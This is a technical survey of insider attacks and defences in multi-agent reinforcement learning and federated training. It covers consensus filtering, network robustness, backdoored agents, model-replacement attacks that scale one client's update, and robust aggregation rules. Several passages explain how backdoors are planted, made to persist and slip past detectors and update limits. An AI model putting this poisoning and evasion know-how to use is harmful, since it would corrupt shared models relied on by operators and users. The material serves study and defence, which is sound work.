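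The last column of the table seems to contradict the theorem of Figura and colleagues. When Blumenkamp and Prorok let the cooperative agents resume training, the team recovered most of its losses and the insider earned less than it had when silent. In the consensus algorithm, continued learning let the insider take over. The results probably differ because of where the honest agents get their rewards. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained the team centrally on its members' actual rewards, so an agent that trusted a false message lost reward and learned to discount such messages. In the consensus algorithm, the insider controls the reward estimate, so more training only makes the honest agents better at serving the insider.

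Recovery might also be harder against an insider that keeps adapting. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work.

### Influence through behaviour alone

An insider may not need to send any messages if its teammates react to what it does. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), a separate learning system picks target actions for the teammates at every step that together would produce the worst result for the team. The insider learns to behave in ways that push its teammates toward those targets. The method measures the insider's influence on its teammates separately from their influence on it, because an insider rewarded for both could score well just by following them around.

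This redirects single actions, although the overall aim is for the team to fail. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has a similar aim and uses a backdoor in one agent, which behaves normally until it observes a certain pattern of movement nearby. The paper tests the attack mainly in battles from the video game StarCraft. Under one training algorithm, a clean team of eight won 95.6% of its battles. A team with the backdoored agent won 93.7% when the trigger was absent and 3.1% when it appeared. Under another algorithm, MAPPO, the win rate fell somewhat less, from 97.5% to 18.4%.

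Recordings of the battles suggest how one agent could do so much damage. It left the fighting but stayed within sight of its teammates, and some of them followed it into bad positions. The others stopped concentrating their fire and spent more time moving. Some of the loss must come from having one fewer fighter, since the comparison team had eight agents that all fought. The defeats and lost reward show that the agent disrupted its team, but a team can lose in many ways, so they don't show that the agent could steer it toward a particular result.

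An operator may have trouble spotting such an agent in advance. Fang and colleagues tried a detector designed for reinforcement learning on nine combinations of map and training algorithm, and it found the backdoor in two. The detector looks for a sudden drop in reward while a suspected trigger is present, but this agent starts to misbehave only after the trigger has gone. Two detectors designed for ordinary neural networks could not distinguish the backdoored behaviour from normal behaviour in the one setting tested.

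### Recent work, and what it leaves open

Some recent attacks on cooperative teams come from outside. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) describes attacks that alter what agents observe, so that they no longer see the same situation and cannot coordinate. It reports that the attacks work across 22 environments, even without access to the agents' policies.

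Two papers from 2026 are more relevant to detecting an insider because they show that a team's reward can be a poor indicator of whether the team is under attack. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies teams that must complete a task while keeping a separate measure of danger low. The attacker chooses harmful actions for the compromised agents, accounting for how the other agents will compensate. The attack caused substantial safety violations while the team's task performance stayed normal.

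*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) makes a related point mathematically, for a team with a central policy and some members that secretly don't carry out their assigned actions. It constructs two situations that produce identical public records under the same attack, so the operator can't tell from those records which situation the team is in. In at least one of them, the team has no shortfall in return, but its shortfall in security grows steadily with the number of episodes.

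The newest defence for the algorithm that Figura and colleagues attacked does not protect against an insider like theirs, because it assumes that every agent is honest and that an attacker can only corrupt messages in transit. In this defence, from *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), agents relay what they hear so that each message arrives by several routes, and a recipient accepts a value only if enough copies match. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) describes a similar method for a simpler learning algorithm. That method requires at least four matching copies if the attacker can corrupt one link per round.

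Under these assumptions, Lee and Panagou prove that the agents learn the same estimates as they would with no attack. In a simulation where ten robots had to form a circle, the agents earned as much reward as an unattacked team, while agents using two earlier defences earned less. But when an insider sends the same false estimate to everyone, all the copies match and the honest agents accept it. Lee and Panagou acknowledge that they assume a weaker attacker, which they chose because exact learning is generally impossible when the agents themselves may be Byzantine.

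## Limiting the insider in consensus learning by discarding extreme values

In local filtering, each agent ignores the most extreme values it receives, which limits even an insider that sends everyone the same false estimate. Each agent needs only an upper limit, F, on how many of its neighbours might be bad, not the insider's identity or the layout of the whole network.

### How the filter works

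In each round, an honest agent does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' estimates and sorts them.
2. It discards the F highest of those above its own estimate, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest of those below its own.
3. It averages the remaining estimates with its own, which it never discards, and then makes the usual small correction from its own data.

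Engineers call the method without the correction W-MSR, for "weighted mean-subsequence-reduced". Sundaram and Gharesifard added the correction so that agents could use the filter while learning.

Suppose five agents all receive one another's estimates, give them equal weight and set F to 1. Three honest agents hold 0, a fourth honest agent holds 9, and the fifth is an insider. The honest agents' mean is 2.25.

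If the insider reports 100 in every round and nobody filters, the others end up at 100. With the filter, each agent at 0 discards the 100 and averages 0, 0, 0 and 9 to get 2.25. The agent at 9 discards the 100 and one of the zeros, and averages 9, 0 and 0 to get 3. They eventually settle at about 2.45, which is close to the right answer.

An insider that reports 0 does more damage. For the agents at 0, the only value above their own is now the honest 9, so they discard it and stay at 0. The agent at 9 discards one zero, averages the rest with its own value and drops to 2.25, then keeps falling towards 0. The insider makes the group ignore an honest member without sending a suspicious number.

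| What the insider reports | Result without the filter | Result with F = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in every round | 100 | 2.45 |
| The highest honest estimate in each round | 3.6 | 3 |
| 0 in every round | 0 | 0 |

The filter therefore does not protect against an insider whose target is 0. It can also give the wrong result when nobody attacks. If the fifth agent were honest and held 0, the true mean would be 1.8, but the filtered group would still settle on 0.

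When the agents also learn from their own data, the insider can keep them from settling on an answer. Sundaram and Gharesifard describe five such agents, one of which is the insider. Three of the honest agents have a cost of *x*² and the fourth has a cost of (*x* − 9)², with slopes capped at some high value. The insider first copies the majority, which then discards the fourth agent's estimate, and everyone moves towards 0. Once they are close, the insider switches to a value above the fourth agent's. The others now discard the insider's value instead, and the fourth agent's data pull the group upwards. The insider can make the group swing between two answers forever by alternating between these two behaviours, even though the honest agents agree with one another and stay between 0 and 9.

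### Which networks allow agreement

Filtering can also stop honest agents from agreeing if the network has the wrong shape. One example is a network of two groups of four agents, where each agent is linked to every other agent in its group and to one partner in the other group. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) includes a drawing of a network with this shape.

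If the left group holds 0, the right group holds 10 and F is 1, each agent on the left receives 10 from only one neighbour and discards it. Each agent on the right likewise discards the only 0 it receives, so the two groups never agree, even with no insider. Groups of a hundred would have the same problem, because each agent would still have only one neighbour in the other group. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) makes the general point that having many neighbours, or a network that is hard to cut in two, doesn't guarantee agreement when agents discard extreme values.

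A property called r-robustness rules out such stalemates. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping, non-empty groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least r neighbours outside that group. The network of two groups is only 1-robust.

Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that the honest agents' estimates converge to one another if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and the step size shrinks to zero. An agent discards at most 2F values in a round, up to F above its own and up to F below. If it has 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group, it must use at least one outside value, so two groups can't both discard every outside value. The result holds for Byzantine insiders, even if there are more than F in total, as long as no honest agent has more than F among its neighbours.

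According to Lee and Panagou, a network in which all *n* agents are linked is *n*/2-robust, rounded up. Tolerating F insiders this way therefore takes 4F + 1 fully linked agents (five for one insider, nine for two), compared with 3F + 1 for the exact agreement procedure of Pease and colleagues. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. If there are at most F insiders in the whole network and each must send all its neighbours the same value, a weaker condition is both necessary and sufficient. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives this weaker condition for plain averaging, and Sundaram and Gharesifard prove it for agents that also learn. Four fully linked agents meet the weaker condition for F = 1.

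Checking a large existing network for r-robustness can be hard, because the problem is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network. Building a robust network from the start is easier. Lee and Panagou describe one design in which each core agent links to every other agent and the remaining agents link only to the core. Ten agents with a core of seven form a 4-robust network, which is more than enough for F = 1. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links.

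### What the filter guarantees

Suppose an agent has at most F insiders among its neighbours, and a false value from one of them survives its filter. Either the agent's own estimate is at least as high as that value, or the agent has discarded F values that are at least as high. In the second case, at most F − 1 of the discarded values came from other insiders, so at least one came from an honest agent. Either way, some honest estimate is at least as high as the false value, and by the same reasoning, some honest estimate is at least as low. The insider can therefore move an honest agent only to a point that the agent could have reached by averaging honest estimates with different weights.

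In plain averaging, discarding extreme values keeps the result between the lowest and highest honest starting values. When agents also learn, the limits are the lowest and highest of the honest agents' own optima, the values that minimise their private cost functions. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that the honest agents end up within those limits wherever they start and whatever the insider does. If all the honest estimates are above the highest optimum, each agent's own data move its estimate down, and the insider cannot pull any of them above the highest honest estimate. The learning steps shrink, but their sum is infinite, so the estimates eventually return to the limits.

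The proof requires one of the network conditions above, convex costs with bounded slopes, and agents that each estimate a single number. Discarding extreme values defeats an insider that never updates if the honest agents' costs are all lowest at the same value. In the earlier example, where four agents had the cost |*x*| and the insider held 10, the honest agents would end at 0.

The guarantee protects the group less when the honest optima are farther apart. If every honest sensor's optimum is a temperature between 20.9 and 21.1, the insider can do almost no harm. If the optima range from 0 to 9, some answers within the honest range are very bad for some members, and the insider has some influence over which answer the group reaches.

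Sundaram and Gharesifard show that part of this error is unavoidable for any method that guarantees agreement within the honest range. Suppose four agents have cost functions centred on 0 and a fifth behaves as if its cost function were centred on 9. If the fifth is an insider, every honest optimum is 0, so the method has to return 0. If the fifth is honest, the best answer is 1.8. The method receives the same messages in both cases, so it also returns 0 in the second, an error of 1.8. For *n* fully linked agents, the unavoidable error can be as large as F/*n* times the distance between the two optima.

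In sparser networks it can be larger. Sundaram and Gharesifard give the example of a fully linked core and a third as many outer agents, each linked to its own three core agents. The network is 3-robust, so the guarantee holds for F = 1. But each core agent has only one outer neighbour, so every outer agent could be an insider without any honest agent having more than one bad neighbour. The outer agents, who make up a quarter of the members however large the network is, therefore have no influence. If the core favours 0 and the outer agents honestly favour 8, the group has to return 0, although the best answer is 2.

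### Why a better method can't avoid the cost

Sundaram and Gharesifard's theorem about invented costs shows that no method can both find the true optimum when everyone is honest and resist an insider.

Four honest agents each have the cost (*x* − 5)², so their best answer is 5. An insider wants them to settle on 10. A group's best answer is the point where the slopes of its members' costs add up to zero. At 10, each honest cost has a slope of 10, for a total of 40, so the insider needs a convex cost with a slope of −40 there. It adopts one such cost, (*x* − 30)².

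An honest agent with that cost would have sent exactly the same messages. A method that always finds the best answer for honest agents therefore has to return 10, and no test can expose the lie. The insider can reach any other target the same way. To bring the group to 30, for instance, it claims a cost centred on 130. This is true however the method works, so extra rounds of messages or a better network won't help.

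The theorem requires bounded slopes, but a quadratic gets steeper without limit, so the costs in the example must become straight lines far from their centres. This doesn't change the example's result as long as the insider can claim a slope of 40. If everyone knew that no slope could exceed 20, the insider could pull only half as hard and could move the group by at most 7.5. The theorem would then no longer apply, because the insider could not invent any cost it liked.

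The theorem does not apply to local filtering, because local filtering does not always reach the true optimum. In this example, the filtered group stays at 5 whatever the insider claims. It also stays at 5 if the fifth agent is honest and has a cost function centred on 30, even though the best answer for all five would then be 10.

### Filtering for agents that learn from rewards

An agent can sort single numbers to find the extremes, but the agents that Figura and colleagues studied send one another long lists of parameters, which have no single order. (Written arguments have no numbers to sort, so debates need other kinds of filter.) Several researchers have filtered each parameter separately, but Figura and colleagues show in their follow-up paper how this can fail.

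In their example, three honest agents earn 1, 2 and 3 in one situation and −3, −2 and −1 in another. They estimate the team's average reward with two parameters: the reward in the first situation, and the change from the first to the second. The correct values are 2 and −4. A Byzantine agent sends 5 and −10 in every round. When the honest agents filtered each parameter separately, their estimate for the first situation rose above 3, more than any of them earned there. Filtering left the second parameter too low, and the agents' own data then pushed the first one up to compensate.

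Figura and colleagues instead reduce each neighbour's message to a single number before filtering. All the agents use the same features to describe a situation, so agent *i* can estimate how far neighbour *j*'s latest reward was from what *j* had predicted:

$$\epsilon_{ij} = \frac{f^T(\tilde\lambda_j - \lambda_i)}{\alpha\,\|f\|^2}$$

Here *f* lists the features of the current situation, *λ* is agent *i*'s own set of parameters before the update, *λ̃* is the set its neighbour sent, and *α* is the step size. In the second situation of the example, both features are 1. If the agents hold the correct parameters, 2 and −4, they predict a reward of −2. For a neighbour that earned −1, this prediction was 1 too low, so with a step size of 0.05 it sends 2.05 and −3.95. The formula then gives 0.1/0.1 = 1, which is the neighbour's error. For the insider's 5 and −10, it gives −30, which the honest agents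 discard.

Each agent then averages the remaining numbers with its own and uses the result to adjust its parameters. The insider can still send any list, but the other agents reduce it to one number and use that number only if it passes the filter. In the two-situation example, this method did not overestimate the reward.

Figura and colleagues prove that the honest agents' estimates converge to one another, and that their policies end up near a local maximum of their own average objective. The proof assumes the following:

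- There are at most F Byzantine agents, and the network is (2F + 1)-robust.
- The estimates are weighted sums of shared features, and rewards are bounded.
- Step sizes shrink, and policies change more slowly than estimates.
- Each Byzantine agent's own behaviour in the environment eventually settles down.

An insider has no reason to satisfy the last assumption. If it keeps changing its behaviour, the honest agents still work for their own team, but their policies may never settle. The filter also acts only on messages, so it cannot stop an insider from physically blocking its teammates. The honest agents can only learn the best response to the blocking.

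The more the honest agents' rewards differ, the further the policies can end up from the maximum, because the insider can influence whose rewards count for more. If all the honest agents receive the same reward, the estimates converge to the correct ones and the insider's messages do no harm.

In the grid test with greedy, faulty and strategic agents, the filtered team learned near-optimal policies under every attack. With no attack, it did about as well as an unfiltered team. These agents used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. They filtered the parameters of the inner layers one at a time and used the single-number method only for the last layer. The test also used the same attacks that had worked on an undefended team. An adaptive attacker would try to send values that survive the filter, as the insider that reported 0 did, and the test provides little evidence about that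 threat.

Lee and Panagou tested a similar filter and got a worse result. Ten robots had to learn which pair to send to each of six tasks at the lowest cost. Their starting estimates were all between 0 and 50, and in each round an attacker replaced the values sent over one link with 10,000. The network was 4-robust, so it met the condition for F = 1, but the robots using the filter still chose the wrong pair for four of the six tasks. Some of those pairs may have cost only slightly more than the right ones, since filtering keeps the estimates near their true values.

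Lee and Panagou explain that filtering makes influence one-sided. An agent may discard its neighbour's value while the neighbour keeps using the agent's, as happened when the agents at 0 ignored the agent at 9 but still pulled its value down. Some agents' costs then count for more than others'. Later methods combine the single-number approach with ordinary filtering, but Lee and Panagou note that these methods also guarantee only a result near the correct one, and that how near is generally hard to determine.

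Some of this error is unavoidable, as it is for agents estimating a single number. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies agents estimating how much reward a fixed set of policies will earn. It shows that no method can guarantee that the agents learn the honest members' average reward, even when every agent is linked to every other, the rewards have no randomness, and the Byzantine agents lie in their messages but otherwise act as agreed.

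Hairi and colleagues then relax the goal to a weighted average, in which some honest agents can count for more than others. When the group has to tolerate F Byzantine agents, the most any method can guarantee is that all but F of the honest agents have some weight. In a team of five with one insider, that means three of the four honest agents. The fourth agent's rewards may count for nothing, and if they are unlike everyone else's, the team may learn to do things that harm that agent.

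## Federated training: how one client adds a hidden behaviour to the shared model

A federated client has no neighbours to pull towards a fixed value, so an insider has to work through the server's aggregation rule, which is usually the weighted average of McMahan and colleagues:

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,u_k$$

Here *G* is the shared model's full list of parameters, and *u* is a client's update, the change that training on its own data made to those parameters. Client *k* has *n_k* examples, and the clients selected for that round have *n* in total. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the server cannot see how much data a client holds, so an insider might increase its update's weight just by overstating *n_k*.

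### One client can choose the average

Suppose five clients have equal weight, and the four honest ones send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2 for one parameter, which add up to 4.2. If the insider wants the average of all five updates to be 3, the total must be 15, so the insider sends 10.8.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that this works against any rule that multiplies each update by a fixed, non-zero weight *λ* and adds up the results. To make the server choose a value *U*, the last of *n* clients sends

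$$u_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i u_i\Big)$$

The insider can do this for every parameter at once, so it can choose the whole model. Giving it a smaller weight doesn't help, because the insider divides by that weight when it computes its update. A weight of zero would stop it, but the server would first have to know which client is the insider. The theorem doesn't apply to rules that are not weighted sums, such as the median, which is 1.1 for the five updates above.

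The proof assumes that the insider knows the other updates, which a real client does not. A rough guess is often enough, because averaging also shrinks the error in the guess. If the insider guesses that the other four clients will each send 1.0, it sends 11 to get an average of 3, and the actual average is 3.04.

Most of the models an insider could choose this way would be useless, and the operator would notice. To redirect the system, the insider needs a model that works normally except where they want it to fail.

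### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, train the insider's model on the group's real task and a small task of the insider's own at the same time. An image classifier might learn to label cars with racing stripes as birds while labelling everything else correctly. They call this a semantic backdoor because it responds to something that occurs in unaltered photographs. Other backdoors respond to an artificial patch of pixels that someone must add to the image when the model is in use.

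A semantic backdoor can do harm without further action by the insider. In one example, an attacker wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. A backdoor in the shared model causes every car that uses the model to make this mistake, so the attacker doesn't have to alter hundreds of billboards.

Backdoors are the clearest case of redirection because the insider picks both the inputs and the wrong answer in advance, so a tester who knows them can count how often the model gives that answer. An operator who doesn't know them has little evidence of the backdoor. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a clean image classifier with a backdoored one on 1,000 ordinary images of the insider's target class. One model classified three more images correctly than the other. But when images from another class carried the trigger, the backdoored model consistently put them in the target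 class.

The insider also has its own reason to preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) notes that nobody will deploy a model that performs badly, so a backdoor in one is useless. Bagdasaryan and colleagues think large networks make it easy to keep that accuracy while adding a backdoor, because they have spare capacity.

### Replacing the shared model

An insider that simply trains on backdoored examples and submits the result has little effect, because the average dilutes its update and later rounds erase what remains. Bagdasaryan and colleagues get round this by enlarging the update. They write the averaging rule as

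$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i$$

where *N* is the number of clients in the whole system, *m* is the number selected this round, and *η* is a server setting that controls how far the model moves. The insider has trained a backdoored model *X* and wants the next shared model to be *X*. Putting *X* on the left and solving for the insider's own update gives

$$u_m = \frac{N}{\eta}(X - G_t) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} u_i \;\approx\; \frac{N}{\eta}(X - G_t)$$

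The exact version uses the same calculation as Blanchard and colleagues, so it requires knowing the honest clients' updates. The approximate version avoids this by assuming that those updates cancel out. This is nearly true once the model is close to convergence, because the clients have already learned what their data have in common. Their remaining updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and move the model in different directions.

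In the five-client example, suppose the four honest updates are 0.2, −0.1, −0.2 and 0.1. They sum to zero, so an insider that wants an average of exactly 3 can multiply 3 by five and send 15. Earlier in training, when the honest updates were 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, sending 15 would have produced an average of 3.84. That error may not matter much for a single parameter, but similar errors across millions of parameters can make the shared model differ from the one the insider trained.

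A backdoor also tends to last longer if the insider attacks late in training. The averaging rule doesn't protect it after the insider's turn, and honest clients keep training the model without any examples of the insider's task. Early in training, their combined updates are large and overwrite the parameters that hold the backdoor. Near convergence, the updates mostly cancel out, so those parameters change more slowly. In a word-prediction test that ran for 10,000 rounds, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors from the earliest rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last for a long time.

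A backdoor also fades more slowly when honest clients rarely update the parameters that store it. A word predictor has a separate set of parameters for each word, and these sets made up 94% of the model in the test. Clients update only the sets for words in their own text, so few of them change the parameters that store a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase.

### The first experiments

The 2018 experiments used two tasks. In the first, 100 clients with uneven shares of the CIFAR-10 photograph collection trained a classifier, and the server selected ten of them per round. The insider wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. In the second, the clients were 83,293 Reddit users, the server selected 100 per round, and the model learned to predict the next word. The insider wanted the model to complete a particular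 phrase with a particular ending, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

One insider took part in one round and multiplied its update by 100. Accuracy on the backdoor task immediately rose to almost 100%, and accuracy on the main task did not fall. Training on backdoored data without enlarging the update had no effect in a single round. The backdoor then weakened over the next 95 rounds, which included only honest clients, at a rate that depended on the trigger. The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one, probably because green cars look more like the honest clients' pictures. Even a poor choice of backdoor, the common phrase "like driving" with the ending "Jeep", stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. In another test, a single update added backdoors for ten phrases, each with at least 90% success, and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage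 point.

The photograph results come from few images, since only 12 to 30 pictures in the collection had each feature. The insider trained on all but three of these, and the test used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of those three. The insider was the only client with such pictures, and a backdoor fades faster when honest clients have similar ones.

Insiders who controlled more than one client had more chances to take part. In the Reddit test, controlling 0.01% of the clients, or about eight, was enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. Poisoned data alone required far more clients, but the paper gives the number as 400 in the introduction and 2.5%, or about 2,100, in the results.

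Lian and colleagues ran a similar attack on CIFAR-10 in 2026, using a small fixed pattern as the trigger. One client that sent a single enlarged update reached a success rate of at least 90%. After 100 honest rounds, four attackers who used the same pattern and sent one update each retained 22.8 percentage points more attack success than the single attacker. This suggests that one update is enough to plant a backdoor, but repeating the attack helps the backdoor last.

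When Bagdasaryan and colleagues limited the size of updates in the word-prediction task and added random noise to the average, the attack needed about 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round.

### One client, few turns, ordinary-sized updates

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies an insider that cannot rely on enlarged updates. The insider controls one of 100 clients, knows nothing about the server's defences, and has 50 rounds in which to attack. Ten clients take part in each round, so the insider can expect to take part in about five.

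Their insider focuses on the trigger, a patch of five by five pixels. It makes several copies of the current shared model, trains each a little differently to imitate the variety among honest clients, and adjusts the patch until it works on all the copies. Two earlier methods serve as comparisons. Neurotoxin (2022) hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom change, and A3FL (2023) tunes its trigger to survive attempts to make the model unlearn it. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images containing the trigger that the model assigned to the insider's chosen class, averaged over the ten rounds after the window closed.

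| One insider's method | Plain averaging | Tight limit on update size | Plain averaging, very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| A3FL | 99.2% | 23.7% | 17.0% |
| DOPA | 100% | 90.6% | 100% |

These figures overstate the insider's effect on the model. When Qin and colleagues applied one of their triggers to a clean model, it succeeded 50.4% of the time. The trigger exploits a weakness that such models already have, so about half of the success requires no insider. Anyone who could train a similar model could make such a trigger. The no-insider run described earlier measures this effect, and for DOPA on CIFAR-10 the right comparison is between 100% and roughly 50%.

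The evidence is cleaner on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset. When the server used a strict filter, the trigger patch succeeded only 0.9% of the time, which suggests that it does little by itself. The insider's success rate was 78.0% with plain averaging and 90.5% with a limit on update size. Some of the gap between those two figures may be noise, since Qin and colleagues used a single random seed throughout and there is no obvious reason why a limit should help the insider. Both figures are still far above 0.9%.

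Zhu and colleagues also let one client of 100 attack for only 100 rounds, during which the server selected it about ten times. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary backdoor had a success rate of 67.0% with no defence and less than 1% against two of the stricter defences. Their method, SPA, reached 99.9% with no defence and more than 98% against all six defences they tested, while accuracy on clean images stayed normal. In SPA, the insider trains the model to represent a triggered image internally in much the same way as a real image of the target class, rather than to attach a label to the trigger. This makes the insider's updates look more like those of honest clients.

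SPA's success also depends heavily on the trigger. With a fixed trigger instead of an optimised one, its success rate fell from 99.9% to 68%, about the same as the ordinary backdoor. Zhu and colleagues describe the optimised trigger as noise that already pushes the shared model towards the target class, so some of the attack's success may again come from a weakness the model had before the insider arrived. Their main persistence result, more than 90% success for over 900 rounds after the attack, used three malicious clients.

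The two papers report very different results for Neurotoxin. With one insider and no defence, Qin and colleagues measured 0.8% and Zhu and colleagues measured 63.8%. Both tests used the same photographs and the same numbers of clients, but the insider had about twice as many turns in Zhu and colleagues' test, and the training settings differed.

Zhu and colleagues also tried three insiders, each with its own target class. With the ordinary backdoor and no defence, one insider reached 87.9% while the other two reached 7.4% and 0.3%, so insiders with different goals can interfere with each other. With SPA, all three exceeded 99%.

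Qin and colleagues acknowledge that optimised triggers have a practical drawback for the attacker, because the pattern won't appear by itself and somebody has to add it to the input. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) argue in *Beyond Corner Patches* that tests should use triggers that could plausibly occur, and they made some with an image editor. One backdoored classifier misreports people's hair colour when they wear sunglasses, and another misreads a stop sign with a small blue symbol above it. These backdoors worked against several defences, but 10% to 20% of the clients were colluding, so the results don't show that one insider could do the same.

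All of these newer experiments use image classifiers. The 2018 word predictor had 10 million parameters, and its results are weak evidence about organisations that jointly fine-tune a large language model. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, which resembles the late stage of training where backdoors lasted longest, so a backdoor might also last here. But the honest clients are teaching the model something new, so at first their updates will tend to agree rather than cancel, and may overwrite what an insider adds. Such a federation would need its own test, with a target phrase or behaviour chosen in advance.

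### Would a real system contain enough insiders?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, think that most research on these attacks assumes attackers who could not exist. Attack papers often let the attacker control a quarter of the clients. For Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for an attacker that can only feed false data to the training software, and at 0.01% for one that can alter the updates themselves.

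They argue that the attack would cost too much. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break their protections, or rent a network of hacked phones, and then keep them hidden from security software. The attacker would also need engineers to keep up with frequent changes in the training program. Controlling even 0.01% of a billion phones would take 100,000 devices, or $2.5 million in hardware. Somebody with that many hacked phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or faking clicks on advertisements. And an attacker who could control a tenth of the clients, such as an employee of the app's maker, could probably control the server too.

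Random selection keeps most of the attacker's clients out of any given round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server selects 50, only about one round in 200 includes any of them. If the attacker controls only one phone among a billion, that phone would be selected about once in 200,000 rounds, even if the server selects 5,000 phones per round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that common tasks converge in fewer than 10,000 rounds.

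Shejwalkar and colleagues ran experiments with 1,000 to 34,000 clients. With plain averaging and 0.01% of clients sending altered updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. For handwriting, they report a loss of about 2 points in one part of the paper and 10 in another. With a simple limit on update size, accuracy usually fell by less than a point, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

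Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* that a lone client has to poison more of its data to have an effect, which makes it easier to detect, and that its backdoor may fade as the other clients keep training. They also consider model replacement less realistic than a slow attack because it usually requires privileged access.

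### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The share of malicious clients explains less of the dispute than one might expect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor using eight Reddit users out of 83,293. That is just under 0.01%, the largest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for altered updates.

One difference between the two studies is the attacker's goal. Shejwalkar and colleagues measure lost accuracy, and they score each attack by the best accuracy the model reached in any round. An attack that does its damage in one late round would barely affect that score. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count a backdoor as a success if it works well for even one round, since a security flaw is dangerous even if somebody later fixes it. They add that operators keep training their models after release, so a client that missed one chance to attack may get another.

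Shejwalkar and colleagues defend treating lower accuracy as the attacker's goal. They argue that a loss of a few points affects every user and that an operator may never notice it, because nobody knows what accuracy the model should have reached. This is a fair reply to the view that accuracy loss always reveals an attack. But backdoors remain a separate problem, and Nakada and colleagues still treated them, combined with model replacement, as the main threat in 2026.

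The two sides also assume different limits on the size of updates. The eight Reddit users succeeded under plain averaging, which let them multiply their updates. When update size was limited, the attack needed 5% of the clients in a round. If insiders make up 0.01% of all clients, a round of 1,000 would include an insider only about one time in ten, and would almost never include the 50 needed to reach 5%.

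DOPA and SPA get past such limits and other defences, but their insider makes up 1% of all clients and a tenth of any round it joins. The 1% is a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow. The setting doesn't match a federation of companies or hospitals either, since those usually have at most 100 members and include all of them in every round. An insider there would have a smaller share of each average but would take part in every round, and neither paper tests that combination.

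Studies of defences often assume something more extreme. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) calls it standard to assume only that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) describes two common models of participation, one in which a fixed share of clients is malicious and another in which a single malicious client is guaranteed a turn every so many rounds. Such assumptions are reasonable worst cases for a defence to withstand, but they are not estimates of how many insiders a system will have.

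The cost argument applies to an outsider that has to break into other people's devices. A malicious participant already owns its client and can alter the software on it. This matters little for phones, because any one phone is rarely selected for training, but in a federation of hospitals it removes most of the cost of an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect little danger there because the members have signed contracts and employ professionals to maintain their systems. Those are reasons to think that an attack is unlikely, but they don't limit what a member's update can do to the shared model under plain averaging.

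## Choosing an aggregation rule for federated training

A server that simply averages client updates lets one client choose the result, so an obvious defence is to combine the updates differently. Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and an insider with equal weight sends 100. The honest updates average 1.05. The mean of all five is 20.84, while the median is 1.1 and would remain 1.1 even if the insider sent a million.

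### How the rules work

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values separately for each parameter. The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately, dropping the F highest and F lowest values and averaging the rest. With F set to 1, it drops 0.9 and 100 and returns 1.1. The filtering agents in consensus learning do much the same, except that each agent always keeps its own value, while a server has no value of its own.

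Taking the median of each parameter separately can lose information. Suppose three clients' updates each raise a different parameter by 1 and leave the other two alone. For every parameter, two of the three values are 0, so the median changes nothing. The geometric median instead treats each update as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. In this example, it raises each parameter by a third, as the mean would. With only one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

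Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed after proving that averaging is unsafe, picks one client's update and discards the others. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its *n* − F − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest total. With five clients and F = 1, each total covers two neighbours. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.02, so the server picks the one with the lower client number. Krum ignores distant updates because otherwise one insider could send a huge update to drag the group's centre away, and a second could win by sending that centre as its own update.

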